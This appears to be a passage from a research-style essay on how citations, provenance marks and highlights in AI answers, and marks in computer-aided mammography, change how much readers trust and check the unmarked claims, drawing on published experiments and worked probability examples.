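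Readers also have to check what a credential records. Google Photos adds a credential to any JPEG edited with its AI tools, but an ordinary edit such as a crop doesn't add one to a picture that has none. Among pictures from an older phone without credentials, the ones that gain a credential in Google Photos are therefore the ones edited with AI. A reader who treats any credential as a seal of authenticity would wrongly trust these pictures more than the rest.

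Google Photos shows the record in a picture's "About" panel, which viewers have to open. Few people opened the explanations in the experiment by Forstner and colleagues, so many viewers will probably never notice whether a picture has a record. They would then be no more suspicious of pictures without one.

### Ignoring a missing mark and taking it too seriously

Either reaction can be a mistake, depending on how many real photographs have marks. Suppose again that 80% of pictures are real, but this time the platform doesn't label AI images, and some real photographs have a mark that no AI image can get. An unmarked picture is then as likely to be real as an unmarked claim is to be true with a perfect checker. The table compares that chance with the beliefs of two readers. One ignores missing marks and always gives an unmarked picture an 80% chance of being real. The other assumes that 90%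 of real photographs have a mark, and so gives an unmarked picture a 29% chance.

| Real photographs with a mark | Chance that an unmarked picture is real | Error of the reader who ignores missing marks | Error of the reader who expects 90% to have marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | +2 points | −50 points |
| 50% | 67% | +13 points | −38 points |
| 90% | 29% | +51 points | 0 |

When few photographs have marks, ignoring the missing ones is almost harmless, while distrusting all unmarked pictures is unfair to most of the people who took them. At 10% coverage, 72 of the 92 unmarked pictures are real. At 90% coverage, 20 of the 28 unmarked pictures are AI-made, so a reader who ignores missing marks trusts these pictures far too much. People who correctly learn to ignore missing marks while marks are rare would therefore have to unlearn the habit as more cameras and platforms adopt marks.

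Some honest photographers lose credibility even if readers know exactly what share of real photographs are marked. When half are marked, average belief in real photographs rises from 80% to 83%, but only because belief in the marked ones rises to 100%. Belief in the unmarked ones falls to 67%. The total loss of belief in real unmarked photographs is greatest when about 70% of real photographs are marked. Above that level, each unmarked photograph loses more credibility, but there are fewer of them.

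## Citations in AI answers and trust in the uncited claims

Adding citations to an AI answer makes people trust the answer slightly more, but none of the experiments described here measured trust in uncited claims that appear alongside cited ones. In theory, the citations could raise or lower that trust. Marked and unmarked photographs in a news feed usually come from different people, but the same AI system writes both the cited and uncited sentences in an answer. Good citations are evidence that the system is careful, which counts in favor of its uncited sentences too. However, a missing citation is still evidence against the sentence that lacks it.

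### How an answer ends up partly cited

An assistant with web access first decides whether to search. If it searches, it sends queries to a search engine, reads some of the results and writes an answer with links to some of the pages. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) put 651 questions repeatedly to OpenAI and Google models, up to October 2026, and compared the results with answers collected earlier. When a repeat involved no search, 83.1% of the earlier answers to the same question had no citation, compared with 7.1% when it did involve a search. All 22,315 links that ChatGPT gave led to pages that its searches had returned.

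An answer with no links therefore probably came straight from the model's training. An uncited sentence in an answer with links is harder to interpret. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search tools, found that these tools typically cite only some of the available evidence for what they write. The claim about the heat pump's lifetime may well come from a page that the assistant links two sentences later.

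Some uncited sentences don't need a source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which tests three open-source research systems, first sorts sentences by whether they need a citation and discards those that don't. Readers have to do this sorting themselves, because an uncited claim that needs a source, such as "a heat pump lasts 20 years," looks the same as one that doesn't, such as "every house is different."

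Developers can also add links after the model has written the answer. For an experiment on trust, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025) had ChatGPT write an answer, searched Google with the finished text and attached the top results as citations. Such links may be relevant and even support the answer, but ChatGPT wrote the answer without using those pages. Readers who assume it did use them would overestimate the research behind it.

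### How often citations support their claims

Estimates of how often a citation supports its claim range from about 31% to 94%, depending on the system, the task and the method. *DeepTRACE* found rates of 40% to 68% for three AI search engines, and 31% to 79% in a comparison made up mostly of deep research agents, which read many pages and write long reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks, where rates ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks that people had given to Perplexity, an AI search engine. The best system scored 65% for citation quality, but that is a grade against a list of criteria and can't be compared directly with the other figures.

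Even at the higher accuracy rates, an answer with several links may include one that doesn't support its claim. If links fail independently, all six in the heat pump answer would support their claims 69% of the time at 94% accuracy and 23% of the time at 78% accuracy.

These rates apply only to claims that have a link. For whole answers, *DeepTRACE* reports the share of statements that lack support. In the comparison of research agents, that share was 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode and between 53.6% and 97.5% for the five other settings. It can include statements with a link to a page that doesn't back them up. None of these measurements gives the number of claims without a citation, so they don't show how much of an answer a reader should expect to be cited. The audit dates from September 2025, and newer models may do better.

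### What links reveal about the system

A simple model shows when links on some claims should raise trust in the others. Suppose a reader thinks an assistant is equally likely to get 90% or 60% of its claims right. Any one claim then has a 75% chance of being true. The company checks a random half of the claims without error and marks the true ones.

Each assistant makes 100 claims. The accurate assistant has 45 marked claims, and 45 of its 55 unmarked claims are true (82%). The weaker assistant has 30 marked claims, and 30 of its 70 unmarked claims are true (43%). A reader who saw only one unmarked claim should give it a 60% chance of being true.

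The marks on the other claims in an answer help the reader work out which assistant wrote it. The accurate assistant's claims are 1.5 times as likely as the other assistant's to be marked (45 against 30) and 0.79 times as likely to be unmarked (55 against 70). If three of four claims are marked, the odds in favor of the accurate assistant are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.79, or about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73. The chance that the unmarked claim is true is 0.73 × 0.82 + 0.27 × 0.43, or about 0.71. This is well above the 0.60 for an unmarked claim seen alone, but below the 0.75 it would be if the company marked nothing.

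If nine of ten claims have marks, the odds rise to about 30 to 1, and the unmarked claim has a 0.81 chance of being true. The spillover effect is positive, and the extra trust is warranted. With one unmarked claim, the effect becomes positive when at least five others have marks. In the heat pump answer, which has six links and four unmarked claims, each unmarked claim has an almost exactly 0.75 chance of being true, so the two effects cancel out.

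However, the result for nine marks depends on the reader being sure that the company checks only half the claims. Even the accurate assistant would get exactly nine marks out of ten in fewer than one answer in 200, so a reader who saw nine should suspect that the company checks far more than half, and would then judge the same answer quite differently.

| Answer | Chance an unmarked claim is true if the company checks 50% | If it checks 90% |
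|---|---|---|
| One claim, unmarked | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Four claims, three marked | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Ten claims, six marked | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Ten claims, nine marked | 0.81 | 0.45 |

A reader who initially thought 50% and 90% coverage equally likely would, after seeing nine marked claims, be almost certain that coverage is 90% and give the unmarked tenth claim a 46% chance of being true. Many links are good evidence that the assistant is reliable, but they also suggest that it usually finds a source when one exists.

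The model also assumes that only true claims get marks. Suppose instead that the assistant adds links to a fixed share of its sentences, whether or not they are true. The links then provide no evidence of its accuracy, and an unlinked claim still has a 75% chance of being true. A reader who mistakes nine links for nine successful checks, and so gives the tenth claim an 81% chance of being true, overestimates that chance by six percentage points. If the assistant is the weaker one, the chance is only 60%. The reader makes a larger mistake about the nine linked claims by treating them as certain.

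Real citations fall somewhere between perfect marks of verification and decoration. Citations from the Claude model that gave exactly ten references every time in July 2025 were close to decorative in one respect, because readers couldn't learn anything about a particular answer from the number of links.

### Random and irrelevant citations

If people trust answers more because of irrelevant citations, some of that trust is unwarranted. To test whether this happens, Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own in March 2024 and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw no citations, one or five. Some of those who saw citations were shown random ones, taken from answers to earlier participants' questions.

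Average trust in the answers was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but trust was 0.27 points lower when the citations were random rather than relevant. Answers with random citations were therefore still trusted about 0.1 points more than answers with none.

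Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but a gap of 0.13 in ratings is weak evidence for this. Judging by the number of ratings and how widely they varied, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.2.

The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is also doubtful. Relevant and random citations both appeared as a bracketed number, and participants could see the web address only by moving the cursor over it, which they did for just 9.8% of the answers with citations. For the other 90%, the two kinds looked the same, so most of the penalty must have another cause. The people who got random links may have been less trusting to begin with. The regression treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes such chance differences look more significant than they are. If a chance difference explains the penalty, random citations may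 have nearly the same effect as relevant ones on people who don't check them.

Data from a public website also suggest that irrelevant citations help an answer win votes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let people put questions to two anonymous AI search systems side by side and vote for the better answer. They collected more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025, and answers with more citations tended to win.

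For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported its claim. The number of supporting citations and the number of irrelevant ones predicted votes almost equally well, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. Voters apparently didn't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones.

Some of the "irrelevant" citations may still have been useful. Miroyan and colleagues note that this category includes pages on related subjects and claims that depart only slightly from the source. The analysis is also correlational, and answers with many links may be better in other ways. Votes also measure preference, and someone can prefer an answer without believing more of it.

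Both studies measured reactions to whole answers. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, answers were at most three sentences long and the citations applied to the whole answer, so there were no uncited claims to compare with cited ones.

### Missing sources as a "red flag"

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that good sources can reduce overreliance. In August 2024, they had 308 Americans answer eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Half of the answers came with three links, and half came with an explanation.

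| Theta's answer | Agreed with it, no sources | Agreed with it, sources |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, but more than two thirds of people still accepted wrong answers that came with sources. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. The links led to real pages with mostly accurate information, so anyone who read them had a good chance of catching an error. Links that *DeepTRACE* would count as inaccurate might not help people catch errors.

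Participants' comments suggest that missing sources can also lower trust. One wrote that an answer without links "was a red flag to me", and 29 said they had gone against Theta's answer when it had no sources. The theory of verification marks predicts this effect. But everyone saw some answers with sources and some without. Without a control group that saw only unsourced answers, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from lower trust in them.

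For right answers with an explanation, sources raised confidence by 0.57 points on Theta's seven-point scale, or about 10% of its length. In the earlier experiment by Ding and colleagues, where each person saw only one kind of answer, citations raised trust by only 4% to 5% of the scale. Part of the difference might come from people rating unsourced answers lower because they had seen sourced ones. But the two studies also asked different questions about different answers, which could explain the difference just as well.

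### What people learn from checking

A reader who checks one link learns something about the others. Suppose half of all assistants cite correctly 94% of the time and the other half only 50% of the time. If the link is correct, the assistant is 1.9 times as likely to be the better kind as the worse, but if it is wrong, the assistant is 8.3 times as likely to be the worse kind as the better. A single bad link should therefore reduce trust in the rest of an answer far more than a single good one increases it.

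People seldom open the sources that AI answers cite. In the small study by Ouyang and Narechania, students engaged more with ChatGPT's references than with those of the other eight assistants, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of 308 participants never clicked on a source, although 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta, the AI in that experiment, was wrong, participants ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

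In a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy (cited in Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*).

For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues interviewed 20 people recruited at their university and watched them use Microsoft's Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. In most cases, seeing citations convinced participants that they needn't look further, especially when an answer sounded plausible. The researchers suggest that participants were used to academic papers, where they could assume that citations were accurate.

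One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. The interviewer asked what one of the linked websites was about, and it turned out to offer training, called "Sage and Thyme", in how to talk to people in distress. The participant might never have noticed this without the interviewer's question. They still found the answer logical, but said the unrelated link might make them wonder whether it was true.

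Others don't seem to draw a wider conclusion from a bad link. Ding and colleagues expected people who discovered a random citation to trust the chatbot's later answers less, but found no significant drop. The finding rests on few cases, and some participants may have glanced at the address without realizing it was irrelevant.

People also differ in how far they generalize from false claims. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 187 users of AI chatbots, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false outputs. About half said such errors hadn't changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss. After seeing an example in the survey, one respondent wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This respondent treated one error as evidence about the whole system. In the two-type model, an error also counts as evidence about the whole system, but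 it lowers trust by less.

### Source labels and proof that an answer was right

The large experiment by Warren and colleagues comes closer to measuring how labels affect trust in a system, because participants saw one answer and then rated how much they would trust the chatbot in general. The answer was about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. It had either no label, a confidence rating, icons showing its sources, or source icons plus wording that expressed confidence or doubt.

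Source icons did not significantly raise this trust compared with no label. Trust was slightly higher with source icons than with a confidence percentage. People also rated answers with source icons as slightly more accurate than those with some of the confidence ratings, but no difference between individual labels was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct. Among people who had seen some indication of confidence, trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The labels no longer detectably affected trust, but trust was now almost two standard deviations higher after a right answer than after a wrong one.

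If source icons barely change trust in a chatbot, any spillover to uncited claims is probably small too, at least after one answer. But participants saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't open the sources, and they couldn't form an impression over several answers. People who use an assistant every day see many links and seldom learn for certain whether an answer was right. Citations could affect them more because they have less of the evidence that outweighed the labels here.

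### Tool results and expert review

Some marks link a claim to a calculation instead of a web page. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that does this for data about visits to online shops. As the model writes, it tags each figure with the stored result it came from. If the chatbot writes that 31.3% of mobile shoppers in South Africa abandoned their carts, a reader can hover over the number to see that it is the difference between the 67.3% who put something in a cart and the 36% who reached the checkout.

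In the first experiment, 90 people rated ten correct statements from a chatbot. One group saw no explanation, another saw computer code, and the third saw the calculation behind each figure. On a scale from −3 to +3, ratings of the chatbot's overall reliability averaged 1.10 without explanations, 2.40 with code and 2.60 with calculations. The explanations changed people's opinion of the chatbot as well as of single claims, which is the first step toward a positive spillover.

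A second experiment, with 90 new participants, included four false statements among the ten. The calculations now highlighted each error in red. People who saw the calculations rated the false statements at −2.17, compared with 0.03 for those who saw code and 1.63 for those who saw no explanation. They still rated the true statements highest, at 2.79. But they rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 0.77, well below the 1.80 from people who saw code.

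Code seems to have made the answers look better supported without always helping participants find errors. Participants who saw it had evidence of the same errors but often missed them, and one concluded that the insights seemed accurate because "the facts mostly matched the code outputs". Those who saw code rated the chatbot as somewhat more reliable than those who saw no explanation, though this difference could be due to chance.

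Every statement in these experiments had the same kind of explanation, so they provide no direct evidence about unmarked claims. Ordinary chatbot answers would contain many such claims. Suppose the chatbot adds that South African shoppers leave because delivery costs too much. The marked 31.3% comes from a calculation, but the visit data don't show why people left. Readers may believe the claim about delivery more because the number beside it is exact and easy to check, even though the marks are evidence only that the chatbot is good at arithmetic.

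AI answers could also carry a mark for expert review, but none of the studies described here tested one. The closest was in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, where one version of the chatbot combined source icons with phrases such as "Plant experts agree". People didn't trust it significantly more than a chatbot with no label. However, a chatbot's statement about what experts think is not the same as a review by an expert.

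Expert review is expensive, so such marks would probably cover few claims, and a missing mark would mean little. It would be worse if readers thought the expert had approved the entire answer. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed made a similar mistake about a high confidence rating, taking it to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

### From whole answers to single claims

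Trust in a whole answer can rise while trust in its uncited claims falls. Suppose readers judge an answer by averaging over its ten claims, and adding links to six of them raises trust in the answer by 4 points out of 100. Trust in the linked claims could have risen by 10 points while trust in the others fell by 5, or trust in both could have risen by 4. The existing experiments can't distinguish between these cases. Most measured trust only in the answer or the chatbot. Law and colleagues asked about each statement, but no participant saw marked and unmarked statements together.

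The interviews suggest why trust in uncited claims might rise. Participants in the study by Seymour and colleagues most often thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarizes what it finds. Someone who believes this has reason to assume that every sentence comes from a web page, and a few links would seem to confirm it. But people who treat an answer without sources as a warning sign may treat an uncited sentence the same way.

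Among readers who skim, citations seem more likely to raise trust in the uncited claims slightly than to lower it, because links are easier to notice than missing ones. Readers who look closely at which sentences have links should be more suspicious of the rest. Interfaces that color doubtful passages or show the evidence for each claim might lead more people to read this closely.

Researchers could separately measure how links affect trust in the system. One group would read several well-cited answers from an assistant, and another would read the same answers without links. Both groups would then read a new answer on a screen they had been told never shows links. Readers would have no reason to doubt the new answer for lacking links, so if the first group believed it more, the difference would come from what the earlier links had suggested about the assistant. A third group could read the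 earlier answers with links, then the new answer with links on only some of its claims. Comparing the first and third groups' belief in the claims left uncited would show how much trust a claim loses when other claims in the same answer have links.

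## Highlighted passages and the checking of unhighlighted text

Highlighting the doubtful passages in an AI answer may lead readers to spend their time on the highlights and miss more errors in the rest, even if they trust the rest no more than before. The best evidence for this comes from medical images. In some laboratory experiments, people whose software marked suspicious spots missed more of the cancers it left unmarked than people who searched without marks. Results from studies of radiologists are less clear. None of the experiments on AI text described here counted the errors people missed outside the highlights.

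### Looking less without trusting more

Suppose two of the ten claims in the heat pump answer are false, and the reader has time to check four. A reader who picks four at random has a 40% chance of checking each false claim, and will find 0.8 errors on average if every check is accurate.

Now suppose the interface highlights three claims as doubtful, and one of them is false. The reader checks those three and then one of the other seven. The reader is certain to find the highlighted error, but the chance of finding the other one falls from 40% to 14%. The average number of errors found rises to 1.1, so the highlights help overall. If all three highlighted claims were true, the average would fall to 0.3.

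This reader doesn't have to believe anyone checked the other seven claims. By contrast, a reader who draws an inference from the missing highlight decides a claim is probably fine and so not worth checking. Both readers check less of the plain text, but a survey of how accurate the plain claims seem would detect only the inference. The spillover effect on belief could therefore be zero even if people miss many more errors.

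Telling people to ignore the marks can help separate the effects of attention from those of inference. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes earlier research by Kunar and Watson in which people searched mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, for signs of cancer. Correct marks helped participants find cancers and incorrect marks led them to miss more, even when they were told to ignore the marks. People trying to ignore a mark are unlikely to reason about what its absence means elsewhere, so the marks probably drew participants' eyes anyway.

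Warnings lead readers to check unmarked text less, both because the warnings draw attention away from it and because readers infer that it is safer. Verification marks give a careful reader a reason to check unmarked claims, but a green highlight draws attention to the verified claims, which need checking least.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study alarms distinguish between compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, such as leaving the building when a smoke detector goes off. Reliance, which has a narrower meaning here than in research on AI advice, means relaxing while the alarm is silent, such as leaving a pan on the stove because the detector would go off if anything burned. A reader of a highlighted answer complies by checking or rejecting the highlighted claims, and relies on the highlighter by reading the rest less carefully.

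In practice, the effects of false alarms and missed fires overlap. False alarms should weaken compliance, since people stop reacting to a detector that often goes off when there is no fire, while missed fires should weaken reliance. In 2007, the psychologists Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested this in an experiment in which 32 students monitored a simulated system with the help of an automatic alarm. An alarm that tended to miss problems seemed to affect only reliance, but one that tended to give false alarms affected both compliance and reliance and reduced overall performance more.

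Readers of AI answers are more likely to notice a highlighter's false alarms than the errors it misses. A reader who checks a highlighted claim and finds it correct has discovered a false alarm, but an error in unhighlighted text usually goes unnoticed because nothing prompts the reader to check it. If the 2007 result also holds for text, the false alarms might at least make readers a little more careful with unhighlighted text.

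### Cancers outside the marks

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a medical image, and a person then decides whether each one is cancer. The person also has to search the rest of the image, just as a careful reader of a highlighted answer has to read the unhighlighted text. In laboratory studies, researchers know where every cancer is, so they can count the ones people miss.

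Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, had 24 people without medical training each search 5,000 images, of which 100 contained a cancer. Red boxes simulated the software's marks. Of the 100 images with a cancer, 60 had a box on the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. About a quarter of the healthy images also had a box. In a separate experiment, 24 other people searched without boxes. Later experiments used several kinds of mass, some cancerous and some benign, which were either rare or common.

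| Cancers missed | One kind of cancer, rare | Several kinds of mass, rare | Several kinds of mass, common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment without boxes | 10.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Box on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Box elsewhere in the image | 14.8% | 24.4% | 24.8% |
| No box in the image | 25.8% | 16.3% | 13.5% |

With one kind of cancer, people missed 25.8% of the cancers in images without a box, compared with 10.2% in the experiment where nobody saw boxes. These extra misses canceled out the benefit of the correct boxes. Across all 100 cancers, people missed 11.5% with boxes and 10.2% without them.

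Part of the loss probably occurred because participants inferred that images without a box were unlikely to contain a cancer. Only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box did, about one in 190, compared with one in 50 overall. Participants therefore had reason to spend less time on these images, and they seem to have done so. They took an average of 0.67 seconds to clear a healthy image without a box, while people in the experiment without boxes took 0.93 seconds.

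An image with a box in the wrong place is more like a highlighted answer with an error outside the highlighted text. When masses were rare, people missed slightly more cancers outside the box than people who never saw boxes, but the differences could easily be due to chance. When masses were common, the share missed almost tripled, from 8.5% without boxes to 24.8% with a misplaced box. A misplaced box can therefore be worse than no box, as it was in both experiments with several kinds of mass.

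The figures for images without a box may make the software look better than it was. When masses were rare, people using the boxes wrongly reported a mass in 32% of the healthy images that had no box, compared with 13% in the experiment without boxes. People who report masses that often will correctly report some cancers by luck. The experiments also had different participants, who were not randomly assigned to search with or without boxes, so some of the differences may come from the people rather than the boxes.

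Rare targets are harder to find even without marks. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. If the same is true of text, readers will miss a larger share of the remaining errors as AI answers become more accurate.

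### Changing how and when the marks appear

Marks can affect a search without covering any part of the image. Patterson and Kunar replaced the boxes with messages beside the images in four experiments, with 36 to 39 students each. Every student searched 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. In two of the experiments, a message appeared only when the software suspected a cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, which read "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the software did not suspect a cancer.

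Students missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only some did. The gap in misses between cancers the software had flagged and those it hadn't was also larger. People seem to check less carefully when given an explicit all-clear than when given no message, so labeling everything isn't necessarily safer than labeling only some items.

Every group had some messages, so the experiments can't show whether the absence of a message led students to miss more cancers than they would have without the software. When only the suspicious images had a message and it read "Cancer Likely", students missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and this result remains unexplained.

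People seem to miss less when they search before seeing any marks. In an experiment by Kunar with 20 people, participants missed fewer cancers when they searched each image before the marks appeared than when the marks were there from the start. The improvement was greatest when the mark was in the wrong place, and false alarms did not increase.

In another experiment with 20 people, the marks appeared only when participants asked for them, which they did for just 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but they also gave fewer false alarms.

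People may search an image less thoroughly even before the software's marks appear, if they know that marks will follow. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image on their first search when they expected marks afterwards. They may have relied on the software to catch what they missed. A reader who plans to press a "check this answer" button might likewise skim the answer first.

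Warning people that the software makes mistakes has had mixed results. Patterson and Kunar cite evidence that people search more thoroughly and rely less on the marks after such a warning. But *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* found that people who knew the software's accuracy made worse decisions than people who didn't.

### Evidence from radiologists

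Radiologists are trained to search an entire image and spend more than a second on it, so these laboratory figures may not apply to them. Kunar and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues that suggests marks can make radiologists find fewer cancers in unmarked areas. But only a few radiologists took part, and cancers were much more common than in real screening.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* found a clear overall benefit from CAD marks. Nineteen radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms that had originally passed as normal, including 31 from women who were later found to have cancer. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of their readings of those 31 sets with the marks and 32.2% without. They also recalled more of the healthy women for further tests, 23.9% with the marks compared with 16.9% without.

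The software marked the site of the cancer in only 16 of the 31 cancer cases. The overall gain combines marked and unmarked cancers, so radiologists could have found more of the marked ones and fewer of the others. Still, any loss outside the marks was smaller than the gain inside them, unlike in the first laboratory experiment. The software also marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases, so the radiologists had to dismiss many false alarms.

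Researchers have struggled to find an overall benefit in everyday screening. A 2011 study of 1.6 million American mammograms, which Yeager describes in the magazine *Radiology Today*, found that the software led to more false alarms without improving detection. Patterson and Kunar cite another large study, by Lehman and colleagues, that also found no improvement. Radiologists may have found more marked cancers but missed more unmarked ones, or the software may have mostly marked cancers that they would have found anyway.

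Newer AI systems can give a separate verdict instead of marking the image. Patterson and Kunar cite research by Ng and colleagues in which an AI used as an independent second reader did about as well as a second human, and sometimes better. If the AI and the radiologist disagree, another radiologist decides. The AI's verdict can't affect where the first radiologist looks as long as they don't see it beforehand.

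Many AI products still put marks on the image, but there is little research on how these marks change a radiologist's search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of chest X-rays, points out that most studies measure accuracy and reading time, while few measure how radiologists look at the image.

### How a text highlighter works

A program that highlights doubtful text usually splits an answer into claims or smaller pieces, scores each one, and colors those whose score passes a threshold. The score may come from comparing a claim with search results or from the probabilities the model assigned to its words as it generated them.

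Word probabilities are easy to misread. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) explains that they measure uncertainty about the next piece of text, not about meaning. If a model gives "about" and "roughly" similar probabilities, the program may highlight the word it uses even though the claim isn't in doubt. The model may give a wrong number a very high probability because that number appeared on many outdated web pages. The program would leave that number unhighlighted, and it would probably look plausible to the reader too.

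The threshold determines how many errors end up in the unhighlighted text. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, ten of which are false.

| Threshold for highlighting | Highlighted claims | False ones among them | Plain claims | False ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight doubt | 30 | 8 | 70 | 2 |
| Strong doubt | 8 | 5 | 92 | 5 |

Even with the stricter threshold, only about 5% of the unhighlighted claims are false, compared with 10% of all claims. But a reader who checks only the highlights will miss half of the errors. With the looser threshold, the same reader will miss two errors but will have to check 30 claims, 22 of which are true.

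Neglecting the unhighlighted text isn't necessarily a mistake, because checking only the highlighted claims can find more errors with less work. A reader who checks 20 claims at random without highlights will find two errors on average, while a reader who checks only the eight claims highlighted under the stricter threshold will find five.

This advantage depends on how good the highlighter is. If it were no better than chance, its eight highlighted claims would contain about one error, and a reader who checked only those would do worse than one who checked 20 claims at random. The highlighting would look the same either way, so readers can only tell whether the highlighter is better than chance by also checking some unhighlighted claims.

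### Experiments with highlighted AI answers

Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct responses. Both effects reflect compliance with the highlights, which sometimes marked errors and sometimes marked correct text.

In the example with 100 claims, a reader who checks all 30 highlighted claims loses only the time spent on the 22 true ones, while a reader who rejects all 30 without checking avoids eight errors but also throws away 22 correct claims. Highlights are therefore more useful to people who can check a claim easily, for instance because the source is beside it. If checking is difficult, rejecting the claim may be the only practical response.

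According to Warren and colleagues, Do and colleagues found that people could check an AI answer's accuracy more easily, and trusted the answer more, when parts of it were highlighted by how factual they were. This added trust could be a problem if the highlighter misses errors. The colors may make an answer easier to check by directing people to a few passages, but people may still miss a mistake in the rest.

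Warren and colleagues cite research in which highlighting the parts of AI-written code that were likely to need editing helped programmers finish faster, and the programmers preferred having the highlights. They may have saved some of that time by skipping the unhighlighted code. That is efficient if the code is correct, but completion times alone don't show whether more bugs remained in it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also mentions earlier studies in which uncertainty highlights reduced overreliance in information search and made AI-written code easier to interpret.

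These findings concern accepted answers, ease of checking, trust and speed, but none shows how often people missed errors in unhighlighted text. Law and colleagues' experiment on shopping data measured how well people judged false statements, but its calculations highlighted every error in red, so the unhighlighted text contained no errors to miss.

Researchers could measure the effect by planting errors in unhighlighted sentences and comparing how often people find them when other sentences are highlighted and when none are. If they also asked people how likely each of these sentences was to be true, they could see whether readers missed errors because they trusted the text more or because they hadn't looked.

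In a closely related study, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check claims that an AI had supposedly taken from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the claims were wrong. Participants saw either the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, or an explanation by another AI. Those who saw the paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and judged the claims about as accurately. The AI explanations also saved time, but people who read them caught fewer errors.

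Directing people to a small part of the source therefore did little harm when they were checking simple facts. But Irons and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people given extracts were faster than people searching the full text, but missed more key information. Extracts seem to work well for checking a single stated fact, but may work less well when the reader needs to notice something the extracts leave out, such as an exception to the subsidy rules three pages later.

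### Gemini's double-check button

Google's Gemini assistant used to offer a highlighter that combined warnings with something like verification marks. A user could press a button under a response, and Gemini would run its statements through Google Search and color some of them. A 2024 version of Google's help page gave these meanings:

| Color | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Green | Google Search found content that was probably similar to the statement |
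| Orange | Google Search found content that was probably different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There was too little information to evaluate the statement, or it wasn't meant as a fact |

A green highlight in Gemini was weaker evidence than it looked, because the linked page wasn't necessarily one that Gemini had used, and Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* warned that content shown as similar might contradict the statement. An orange highlight could mean either that another source contradicted the claim or that the search found nothing to match it.

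Plain text was even harder to interpret, since it could contain an opinion or a factual claim that the feature could not evaluate. The feature also skipped code and some tables. If the heat pump answer included a table comparing the prices and lifetimes of five models, and the feature skipped it, a reader who checked every orange sentence and nothing else would not have checked any of those figures.

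The colors may also have led readers to check claims in the wrong order. A factual claim that a search can't evaluate is probably more likely to be false than one that matches a web page, so a careful reader would check the orange claims first, then the unhighlighted factual ones, then the green ones. But green and orange text both stand out, and both could come with a link, so readers probably gave the unhighlighted claims the least attention. Google's definition of "no highlight" could have corrected this, but only for users who looked it up.

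Because users had to press a button to see the colors, many answers were probably never colored. The people who pressed it were presumably already willing to check something, so the colors mostly affected where they looked.

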